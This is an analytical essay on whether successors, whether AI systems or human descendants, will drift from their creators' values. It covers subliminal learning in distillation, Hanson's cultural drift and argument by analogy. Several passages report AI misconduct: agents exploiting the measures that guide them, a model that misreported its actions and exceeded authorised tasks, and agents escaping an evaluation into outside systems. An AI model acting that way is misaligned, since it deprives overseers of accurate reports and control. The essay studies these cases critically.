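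Developers also rely on models to extend patterns beyond their training examples. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay points out that chat assistants can follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction training was in English. If a few thousand examples of bad code can make a model say cruel things about people, examples of good conduct may also improve its behaviour in situations those examples don't cover. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is stronger.

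It also doesn't show that the model acquired a stable wish to harm people, since the model gave acceptable answers to the same questions about four times in five. We would worry about a person who recommended enslaving humanity a fifth of the time, but we would find it hard to say what they valued.

### A liking for wolves

Developers often train a new model, the *student*, on the output of another model, the *teacher*. They call this *distillation*. A trained successor can therefore resemble an earlier model as well as its own developers.

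Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that student models can pick up traits that their training data never mention, and called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For wolves, they told the teacher model in its system prompt that it loved wolves, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies without telling it anything about wolves. They then asked the student 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. Before this training, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. In one version of the experiment, this rose to 50.4 per cent.

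Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same parameters. Here is a simplified version for a teacher that got its trait by fine-tuning. Call the shared starting parameters θ, and suppose that fine-tuning moved the teacher a small distance, to θ + δ. This changes its outputs by about *J*δ, where *J* records how much each output depends on each parameter. Now train the student, which is still at θ, to match the teacher's outputs. One small step of training, which reduces the squared difference between their outputs, moves the student by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

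δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η|*J*δ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, the same parameter may serve a different function in each model, and this guarantee no longer holds.

Several results fit this explanation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that could count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. The researchers trained a copy of the teacher's base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and the copy's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points. With a different fine-tuning method, it rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent. But a student built on a different base model scored 9.8 per cent before training and 9.5 per cent after.

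*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports attempts to pass a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between two families of models, OLMo and Qwen. Across the six combinations, the largest increase in how often a student named its teacher's favourite animal was 1.3 percentage points. A Qwen student named dogs 10.1 per cent of the time before learning from an OLMo teacher that loved dogs, and 5.2 per cent afterwards.

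Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a shared base model helps a great deal but isn't always necessary. They trained thousands of students on number lists, along with control students whose teachers had no special liking for an animal. They then counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did:

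| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
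| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Pythia and OLMo are families of fairly small models that researchers can study in detail. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Commercial developers might therefore see a smaller effect.

How often the teacher used each number partly explains the Pythia results. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, the new lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. In the OLMo models they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, so more of the preference there must have depended on how the numbers were arranged.

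Tang and colleagues also tried a kind of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The student could learn from the probability the teacher gave to animal words, even when no such word appeared in the text. In a related experiment, when the researchers left animal names out of the comparison between student and teacher, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

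Nief and colleagues' results suggest that the students' liking for wolves is very shallow, if it is liking at all, because it depends heavily on the system prompt. The 50.4 per cent figure is for a Qwen model that had the same system prompt in training and testing: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Without that prompt, the same student mentioned wolves 12.9 per cent of the time. Another Qwen student, trained with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves 97.9 per cent of the time when tested with that prompt, but 0.9 per cent of the time with a prompt identifying it as Qwen.

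*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also raises doubt about whether students pick up their teacher's preference for an animal or merely the idea of the animal. These studies can't distinguish the two because their teachers favour the animal. Students of a teacher that hated wolves would be a useful comparison. If they also named wolves as their favourite, they would have learned to bring up wolves rather than to share their teacher's opinion of them.

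Nief and colleagues think the whole effect depends on how researchers fine-tune the students. Most used *LoRA*, a cheap method that leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If **W**₀ is a table of original parameters, the new table is

**W** = **W**₀ + (α/*r*)**BA**

where **B** and **A** are much thinner tables, *r* is their *rank* and α sets the size of the addition. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In the wolf experiment, students named wolves 1 per cent of the time at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22 per cent at rank 256. Nief and colleagues found no effect when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did find one in a small Pythia model, so "artifact" is probably too strong a word, but both sets of results show that the details of training matter.

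According to the bleak argument, trained successors lack the rich inheritance that a child gets from its parents. These experiments show that one model can inherit traits from another without anyone intending it, and that closely related models usually inherit more. But the inherited traits may be good or bad, and a model can resemble another model without resembling us. A developer who distils a model with a hidden flaw may pass on the flaw even after removing every mention of it from the data.

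### Agents that change as they work

A successor may also keep changing after its developers finish with it. Some *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) store memories of earlier work, write their own tools, revise their working methods or retrain their underlying model. For example, an agent that handles complaints might learn that refunds earn its best ratings and start offering them to customers who have no complaint.

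*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines changes of this kind and finds that agents can become less safe as they change, exploit the measures meant to guide them, and create and reuse insecure tools. This happened even to agents built on some of the best models of the time. Adding instructions to their prompts helped but was far from a complete solution.

This resembles value drift, because nobody chose the changes and no argument persuaded the agent to make them. But in some cases the agent's underlying aims, if it has any, may not have changed. For example, an agent that reuses an insecure tool may just not have noticed the problem. A person who keeps a record of the agent's memories and tools can also delete the bad ones, whereas we can't remove the bad parts of a grandchild's upbringing.

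### A newer model that was worse at staying within limits

Successive commercial models from the same developer offer a more practical test. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't name. Without their names or scores, we can't tell how large the decline was.

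Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model did improve at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. Training the model to persist may also have made it less willing to stop and ask, but OpenAI has not yet found the cause.

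The case is evidence against the hope that each new model will behave better than the one before. But the developer also noticed the change for the worse and withheld the successor, whereas the full bleak argument depends on nobody being able to correct such a change. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to reward the right behaviour in further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Developers don't always catch problems in time, however. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

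The tests measured what GPT-6.1 Astra did, and several different aims could explain it. The model may have cared more about finishing the task than about permission, had a habit of carrying on, or misunderstood what the user had allowed. Belrose and Pope discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. Where most black dots are flies, the frog eats equally well either way. They conclude that there need not be a precise inner aim to discover, and that a system has the right aims in every sense that matters if it behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet.

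That is a sensible standard for a frog in its usual surroundings or a chatbot that answers questions about recipes, but the bleak argument is about successors that gain far more power than any system had when its developers tested it. A frog that snaps at black dots may starve if someone moves it to a place where the dots are specks of soot, and we couldn't have predicted this from how many flies it had caught before.

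## Measure how far human descendants depart

Nobody has yet seen an AI system take over the future from its developers, but people have handed the world to their children about 4,000 times in the last 100,000 years, at 25 years to a generation. Hanson thinks this record should worry anyone who fears changed values. In a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that "our default future was never going to be aligned", even without AI. He has three premises:

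1. Humans are culturally very plastic, so similar babies can grow up to hold very different values.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. In the next century or so, the rate of technological and economic change will probably rise more than fiftyfold.

If he is right, our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and habits. This may happen while some of us are still alive, and we would then be in conflict with people more powerful than us.

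In one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. A few hundred years ago, he says, it doubled every 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago every 250,000. Suppose each doubling changes values by the same amount. Then 150 years at today's rate change values as much as 10,000 years did at one doubling per millennium. If growth became 50 times faster, the economy would double in under four months, and someone who lived to 80 would see as much change in values as 4,000 years would bring at today's pace.

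Hanson compares a future of fast-changing human descendants with one in which a single AI system rapidly improves itself and takes over. The AI would come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, but he doubts this difference can matter so much. It would change faster, though he finds the assumed speed implausible. It would also be less likely than a whole world of successors to respect the property of people who had become obsolete. Even with human descendants, he says, we can't count on retiring and living off our investments if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would now. Anyone who trusts human descendants far more than machines must think them far less likely to kill the generations before them, however fast their culture changes, and Hanson asks how sure we are of that.

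### What has changed and what hasn't

Hanson told Grace that values have changed on any topic people might care about, including gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology. Grace replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that instrumental values, which people hold for the sake of something else, change a lot, but that the underlying core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed much less. She enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind enjoying a different food instead, but she wants to keep having food she enjoys.

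Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He also thinks we can't tell which of our own aims are the core ones. We may want profits so that people will like us, or want to be liked so that we can make profits. Grace agreed that we often don't know.

Hanson gave Mowshowitz more specific examples, including lost respect for gods, lineages and elders, and putting romance before duty to family. If people honour elders mainly for instrumental reasons, we would expect them to stop once elders no longer own the land or know the most useful things. Hanson could accept this prediction, since he also thinks circumstances shape values. He and Grace disagree about whether anything stays fixed while circumstances change. He wanted her to accept that human values could change to any degree, and cited anthropology as evidence of how much they vary. But his examples show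 only that people can live by many different rules, not that they could become indifferent to pain or company. Grace suspects that our biology rules some values out.

Mowshowitz thinks most ancient people would approve of our values on reflection. He also says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, though not very happy about it. He would say the same of most past human civilisations, which he attributes to how physical, biological humans work. This judges their values by ours, and the ancients might be less forgiving of us. Mowshowitz accepts that those with strong religious beliefs might think our world very bad. He and Hanson also agree that most people would at first be repelled if they could see a billion years ahead.

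### What parents pass on

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes*, compared 3,751 young people and adults in Germany with both of their parents. Interviewers asked each family member separately how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. If one parent's answer was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the child's was about 0.16 standard deviations higher. If both parents' answers were that much higher, the child's was about 0.32 higher, the same difference as being 15 years younger. Children also resembled their parents in how far they trusted other people, their mothers more than their fathers.

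The researchers then shuffled the families 500 times, giving each child random parents from the same region. The children resembled these strangers less than they resembled their real parents, but the correlation with the strangers was always positive. So people seem to pick up attitudes from those around them as well as from their families.

Twin studies help separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, whereas fraternal twins are no more closely related than other siblings. If identical twins are more alike in their attitudes than fraternal twins, genes are probably part of the reason. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes an Australian study in which identical twins' scores on a conservatism scale correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. In an American study of twins who grew up apart, the *heritability* of conservatism was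 0.56, meaning that genetic differences accounted for just over half of the variation among participants.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) studied 1,440 German families with twins. Authoritarianism here means wanting collective security and established conventions and rejecting social change. Social dominance orientation means wanting a hierarchy of groups that favours one's own. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through both genes and upbringing, but upbringing had a negligible effect on social dominance orientation. After correction for measurement error, experiences that relatives did not share explained 14 per cent of the variation in authoritarianism and 37 per cent of that in social dominance orientation.

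Adoptive families provide another check, because the parents raise children who don't carry their genes. Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families with children over 30 in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*. They found that parents passed on most of the seven attitudes in the study both through genes and in other ways. The effect of genes was largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effect of the home parents provided was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

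These studies explain differences among people who live at the same time, but they can't show how far a whole society might change. Height is highly heritable, yet in many countries people grew much taller during the twentieth century because they ate better and had fewer childhood illnesses.

### If nothing else held values in place

Suppose that children get their values only from their parents, with some noise. Measure a value in standard deviations from the average, and call it *x*₀ in the first generation and *x*ₙ after *n* generations. If *r* is the correlation between parent and child, then

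*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ + *e*

where *e* stands for every influence that has nothing to do with the family's earlier values. Each generation multiplies what remains of *x*₀ by *r*, so the correlation between the first generation and the *n*th is *r*ⁿ.

Dohmen and colleagues report that one parent's effect on a child's willingness to take risks is about 50 per cent larger if they leave the other parent out of the calculation. This makes *r* about 0.24 for a child and one parent. The true figure may be higher, because noisy answers make people look less alike than they are. If 60 per cent of the variation in answers reflects real differences in attitude, the corrected correlation is 0.24/0.6 = 0.40. That much noise is plausible, since the short authoritarianism scale that Kandler and colleagues used had a reliability of about 0.6. The last row of the table is for a far closer resemblance than this.

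| Parent-child correlation | Child | Grandchild | After 4 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.0000006 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

By this calculation, a woman's attitude to risk is almost uncorrelated with that of her great-great-grandchildren, and even a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.35 after ten generations, or about 250 years. But this is the wrong model for a whole society, so it supports Hanson less strongly than it seems to.

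Suppose the woman is a daredevil, two standard deviations above average. With *r* at 0.24, we should expect her child to be 0.48 above average and her grandchild 0.12. Her descendants are losing what made her unusual and becoming ordinary members of their society. If we write *m* for the society's average, the full equation is

child = *m*(new) + *r* × (parent − *m*(old)) + *e*

The correlation *r* tells us how much of a family's difference from the average survives. It tells us nothing about whether the average moves.

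Suppose the parents in three families score 2, 5 and 8 on some value. If their children score 5, 8 and 2 respectively, the correlation between parents and children is −0.5, but the society has the same mix of values as before. If the children score 4, 7 and 10 instead, the correlation is 1, although the children in every family score two points higher than their parents.

Several things can keep the average stable. Children learn from neighbours, teachers and friends, so a child whose parents are unusually cruel still meets ordinary kindness elsewhere. Each generation inherits similar bodies and brains, so a taste for sweet things or a fear of falling doesn't depend on what parents teach. Institutions can also pass values directly to later generations. A girl can read the same scripture as her great-great-grandmother or live under the same constitution, even if nobody in between cared about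 either.

Some cultural differences are very old. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, trace some of the distance between today's cultures to differences in how diverse their prehistoric ancestors were. They also find that a common environment and shared norms make people within a society more alike. If whole societies lost three-quarters of their distinctiveness each generation, the effects of those prehistoric differences would have vanished long ago.

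But the same influences can also shift everyone in the same direction. A new law or school curriculum reaches all families at about the same time, and children who copy their neighbours will do so even when the neighbours change for the worse. To see how far human descendants depart, we have to measure how far the average moves.

### Forty years of answers

The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to people around the world since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers to 40 of these questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022, mainly to find out whether countries were becoming more alike. Countries had moved further apart on 27 of the 40. The spread between countries grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is important in a child.

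Some of the averages moved a long way:

| Country or territory | Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Obedience is an important quality in children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistan | Obedience is an important quality in children | 32% | 49% |
| Australia | Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Pakistan | Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Canada | Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
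| Hong Kong | Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The figures for Canada and Hong Kong cover about 20 years, and the others up to four decades.

These are some of the most dramatic cases. Across all questions and countries, a country's distance from the rest of the world grew by an average of only 0.05 on a standardised scale. Answers about individual freedom shifted steadily in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but hardly changed in Asia and Africa. Countries close to each other also became more alike.

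The survey supports Hanson's first premise, since Australians and Pakistanis gave fairly similar answers about obedience at first and then moved in opposite directions within a lifetime. It gives weaker support to the second premise, that cultural change tracks economic change. According to *Cultures and Persons*, the political scientist Christian Welzel found that growing wealth and a shift towards values of individual freedom predicted each other in 49 nations, but he had to estimate some of the missing scores. Jackson and Medvedev found that richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values, but saw no clear link in Asia or Africa.

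The same economic growth can have different effects on values, as Canada and Hong Kong show. In both, income per person doubled from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose by 0.25 in Canada and 0.15 in Hong Kong. The share of people who called responsibility an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong but fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada. Hanson claims only that the rate at which values change roughly tracks growth, so he can allow for values changing in different directions. But then we can't use growth to predict what our descendants will value.

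The divergence has also slowed. In 33 countries with answers from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but the gap didn't change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. Values could still be changing if countries are changing together. An eighth round of the World Values Survey, planned for 2024 to 2026, should give a better idea of the trend.

The third premise is a forecast, so no survey can test it. We also can't simply multiply past changes by 50. Australians' acceptance of divorce rose by 0.29 in about four decades. At that pace it would reach the top of the scale in another 36 years, and at 50 times that pace it would take less than nine months. After that, any further change would have to be in values the question doesn't measure.

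### What a survey answer shows

An answer can change while the value behind it stays the same. A farmer in Pakistan and an office worker in Australia may both want their children to do well, but disagree about whether obedience will help. Grace calls this kind of change instrumental. People may also change what they are willing to tell an interviewer. As divorce becomes respectable, some who privately accepted it all along will start to say so.

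Still, survey answers often predict behavior. Dohmen and colleagues cite an experiment with 450 people in which answers to the question about risk predicted who would gamble for real money. In another, with 429 people, answers to the questions about trust predicted how much money people would send to a stranger who might keep it. Measurement error can also make people's answers seem to change more than their views do. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports that political attitudes are much more stable than many researchers have assumed, partly because earlier work had not allowed for this error.

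The choice of questions matters even more. Researchers ask about issues that divide people, such as abortion, divorce and religion. They rarely ask whether it's good for your children to survive or bad to be in constant pain, because nearly everyone would give the same answer. So a survey can easily miss the values that Grace thinks have stayed the same. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that their 40 questions don't cover every value and that a different set might give different results.

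The figures therefore show large departures in some values over one lifetime. Whether these are losses depends on the standard. For an Australian who thought divorce was wrong in 1981, the change is a loss by the values she held then. It may not be a loss by the values she would hold on reflection, if she opposed divorce because it left mothers without an income and later learned that this had become less common. The survey didn't ask people why they gave their answers, so it can't settle the question.

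### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

In 2023 Hanson was fairly relaxed about change. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argued that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones. He says culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least 10,000 years, so he counts anyone or anything that inherits our culture as a descendant. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson's most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances.

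By 2024 Hanson had begun to doubt it. At Manifest, a forecasting conference, he said he was scared by *cultural drift*, which he called "a really big fundamental problem". *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out his reasoning. He thinks competition between species does more to produce well-adapted creatures than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. A society that adopted a ruinous custom used to fail, and societies with better customs replaced it. But he says there are now far fewer cultures, and they seldom fail because there is less famine and war.

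Hanson argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture among the world's elites. He says activists win admiration for big changes that mostly have nothing to do with survival. In his view, the main selection pressure left is that some cultures have more children than others, which takes centuries to have an effect.

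An invented example shows why the number of cultures matters. Suppose each culture has a one-in-ten chance each century of taking up a custom that will eventually ruin it. If there are 1,000 independent cultures, about 350 will have avoided such customs after 1,000 years and can replace the others. If there is only one culture, it has a 65 per cent chance of taking up such a custom in that time, and no other culture could then replace it.

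Hanson calls a custom harmful when it is *maladaptive*, meaning that people who keep it leave fewer descendants or fewer people who carry on their culture. This standard differs from the originator's values on reflection, since someone might gladly accept a smaller population in return for freer lives. Hanson answers in his blog post *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", so people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need those descendants to exist. That is true, but survival is only a necessary condition for a good future, and a culture could survive for a very long time without being good.

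Hanson doesn't expect higher birth rates to solve the problem either. Even if a fast-growing group took over the world, as Christians took over the Roman Empire, he thinks it would become rich and peaceful, produce its own activists and start to drift. Political values also don't seem to affect birth rates consistently. Fieder and Huber (2018), in *Political Attitude and Fertility*, studied 152,380 people in the World Values Survey and found that people at both political extremes had more children than people in the middle, especially on the right, but the pattern was inconsistent when each country was analyzed separately.

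Jackson and Medvedev's findings also bear on Hanson's worry, because more variety in the world's values leaves more for selection to act on. In *World Value Drift*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the findings "mildly good news", since most of the world hasn't followed the rich West. But he thinks there is still far too little variety. He suspects that elites everywhere are closer to the Western trend and that other people will eventually follow them.

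One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that selection isn't the only way to correct mistakes. Science has produced better crops and vaccines, so a society no longer has to die of famine or plague before others learn from it. The reader granted that some problems may be too subtle for science to solve this way. A trial can show within months whether a vaccine works, but we may need several generations to learn how a new kind of family affects a society.

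Another reader on Overcoming Bias thinks much of what Hanson calls drift is a move from irrational norms to rational ones, now that societies depend less on the old norms to succeed. If so, the people who held those norms might approve of the change on reflection. We would have to check each norm separately, since a change can seem rational to those who make it and still do harm they didn't foresee. Another comment there complains that Hanson has identified only one maladaptive trend, which is weak evidence for a general breakdown.

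In a third reply, an Overcoming Bias reader accepts much of the argument but doubts that people are bound to judge social change badly. The reader thinks some people can reason about its long-term effects fairly well but are drowned out in today's public debate. The reader admits that this partly supports Hanson, because a culture that has damaged its own debates will find it harder to correct anything else.

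Hanson's new worry is also in tension with the third premise of his 2023 argument. In the discussion of *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, one reader questioned his view that innovation will stagnate as populations shrink. Someone replied that the best models and data predict less innovation with fewer people. If so, growth should slow rather than become 50 times faster, unless machines do the innovating. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he is "a bit more optimistic" about solving cultural drift if AI reaches a broadly human level before our civilisation falls.

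Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson saying that he now sees his own culture as broken and feels betrayed by it. He thus accepts part of the view he argued against in 2023, when he pointed to the long history of changing human values and complained that people hold AI to a much stricter standard than their own grandchildren. He now thinks that human cultures, left to themselves, can change in ruinous ways, so he can no longer use ordinary descendants as an example of change we need not fear. He still differs from Yudkowsky, who fears successors who flourish while caring about nothing we value. Hanson's fear is that our successors will not flourish at all.

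## Run the test on every kind of successor

Hanson's change of mind about human descendants matters for the proves-too-much test because a comparison case is useful only while we are confident of our verdict on it. Most people are still confident that their grandchildren won't make the future worthless. What follows from that depends on how one argument can refute another.

### How one argument refutes another

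In *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, Juthe (2008) imagines someone who argues that there are probably no moral principles, because even rational people disagree about what they are. An opponent answers that people also disagree about the exact heights of mountains, yet mountains have heights. This answer shows that disagreement isn't a good enough reason to deny moral principles, but it doesn't prove that they exist. Similarly, a comparison with grandchildren might refute an argument that AI systems will ruin the future, but it couldn't show that they won't.

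A counterexample, such as the harmless daughter, refutes only a claim about all cases. A doctor who infers measles from red spots and a fever isn't claiming that everyone with those symptoms has measles, so one patient with something else doesn't refute her. Juthe points out that a parallel argument can also work against reasoning like the doctor's, which aims only at what is likely. That makes it useful against the fragility thesis, which is also a claim about what is likely.

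A parallel can show that an argument fails without showing where, as with Gaunilo's island. In an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, a general knows that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army will perish unless it withdraws. He is sure that he must not lose the army, and equally sure that he must not withdraw, because that would let down his allies. He concludes that the enemy isn't advancing in overwhelming strength. Mackie used the example to criticise an argument that something like a god must govern the universe, because otherwise duty and self-interest would sometimes conflict. Juthe thinks both arguments depend on the same unstated premise, that we can discover facts about the world by working out what it would be rational to do.

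The three-line successor argument has a gap of this sort because it leaves out power. If it gives an absurd result about grandchildren, the result may show only that gap.

*By Parity of Reasoning* (Woods and Hudak, 1989) describes an argument by analogy as an argument that two other arguments are both good or both bad, because they share the structure that makes them so. Woods and Hudak think such arguments help most when two people have reached a stand-off and each finds the other's reasons irrelevant or question-begging. People who can't agree about AI may still agree about grandchildren. If they also agree that the two arguments share a structure, they can use their agreement about grandchildren to make progress on AI.

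The hard part is deciding whether the structure really is the same. Woods and Hudak examine Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of ending a pregnancy that results from rape. Thomson asks you to imagine that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to an unconscious violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. She expects you to agree that you may disconnect yourself anyway. Woods and Hudak list the features that seem to produce this verdict: you didn't consent, the connection might last for months or for life, you can't move about, you have no privacy, people laugh at you, and you can't earn a living. They argue that pregnancies generally lack most of these features, so the parallel fails as it stands. A defender of Thomson might reply that the lack of consent is the feature that matters.

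Their method is useful whoever is right about pregnancy. Before we apply our verdict on grandchildren to another successor, we should list what makes us comfortable with grandchildren. The list might include their human bodies, the years they spend with us, and the fact that none of them will rule the world alone. A difference between the cases matters only if it affects how well the premises support the conclusion. For example, it doesn't matter that grandchildren have legs and language models don't, because none of the premises is about legs.

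Woods and Hudak call an analogy *soft* when one case lacks some important features or has them only to a degree. Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, accepts that arguments by analogy are about other arguments, but thinks Woods and Hudak's theory has problems when we weigh reasons against each other. For example, a difference in values might be a reason for concern about both grandchildren and machines, but another reason might outweigh it only for grandchildren.

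### The four steps

To run the test on an argument about a successor:

1. Replace the successor's name with a blank wherever it occurs.
2. List some comparison cases and write down your verdict on each.
3. Put each case into the blank and check whether every premise is true of it.
4. Look for clashes, where every premise is true but the conclusion contradicts your verdict.

The verdicts come before the premises because you may be tempted to adjust a verdict once you can see its consequences. If a premise turns out to be false of some case, there is no clash, and you have learned only that the argument needs that premise. Belrose and Pope did something similar when they replaced AI systems that scheme with networks that overfit.

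Almost anyone could fill the blank in this version of the three-line argument: the values of ___ will differ from ours; differences in values matter greatly; so a future in the hands of ___ will be worth little.

The full argument for fragility is more demanding. Three of its premises mention the successor:

- ___ will leave out part of what makes a future good, or give it the wrong weight.
- ___ will control most of what happens, and nobody will be able to correct it.
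- ___ will optimise the future very hard for a single set of values.

The other premises are about what makes a future good and what hard optimisation does to the things it neglects, so their truth doesn't depend on which kind of successor the argument is applied to.

### From other people to oneself

*An even deeper atheism* applies the test to living people. Carlsmith starts with two futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined, the endless repetition of one perfect experience and a life of simulated friendship and discovery. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with futures like these. If they would still be content on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning they are *paperclippers* relative to him. The word comes from a thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith uses it for anyone whose ideal future would be worthless by someone else's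 values.

A defender might answer that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. He also thinks that Yudkowsky's reason for expecting an AI system's reflection to lead it away from our values applies to people too. The reason is that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing corrects ultimate aims in the same way, so careful thinkers could settle on many different sets of aims, each internally consistent.

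Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to have a tangle of conflicting drives, and their final aims to depend on how they happen to resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this also describes humans. The argument from extreme optimisation, as Carlsmith states it, sets no lower limit on the size of a difference that can do damage. So although people share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, and AI systems don't, nobody has shown that this similarity is enough to prevent the damage.

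He quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with the trains around San Francisco to show how far people's values might diverge. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all go the same way. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral theories likewise agree about everyday matters such as stealing from the poor, because people built the theories to fit those cases. If we follow the theories to extremes, Alexander says, a utilitarian should fill the universe with rats on heroin and a religious moralist should have everyone singing hymns in enormous cubes of semiprecious stone.

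Even two kinds of utilitarian who would both vote to cure a painful disease can disagree about which future is better. Suppose one future contains a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering, and another contains nothing at all. A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness, scores the two futures 999,999 and 0, and prefers the first. A negative utilitarian counts only suffering, scores them −1 and 0, and prefers the empty one.

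Carlsmith then makes the difference smaller. He uses an example suggested by Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future, in which classical utilitarians split on reflection into groups with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure. One group wants to fill the universe with hedonium-1 and another with hedonium-2. Yudkowsky has said that if you alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the future it produces falls off quickly. If he is right, each group would count as paperclippers by the other's standards.

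How much each group would lose depends on how it values pleasures that are nearly right. If the first group thinks hedonium-2 is 99 per cent as good as hedonium-1, it loses 1 per cent of the value when the second group gets its way. If it thinks hedonium-2 lacks whatever makes pleasure worth having, it loses everything. We can't tell which view a group holds just from knowing that they are all classical utilitarians.

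The last successor to test is your own later self. Your values change slightly when you read a book, fall in love or get indigestion. If small differences in values are ruinous, your later self is a paperclipper by your current standards. You could save the future only by taking control of it right now, before anything else changed you, and that moment would pass before you had worked this out.

If the book contained a good argument, your new values may be the ones your earlier self would have reached on reflection. Carlsmith avoids this problem by stipulating that reason had nothing to do with the change. A change caused by indigestion fits that stipulation better than one caused by most books.

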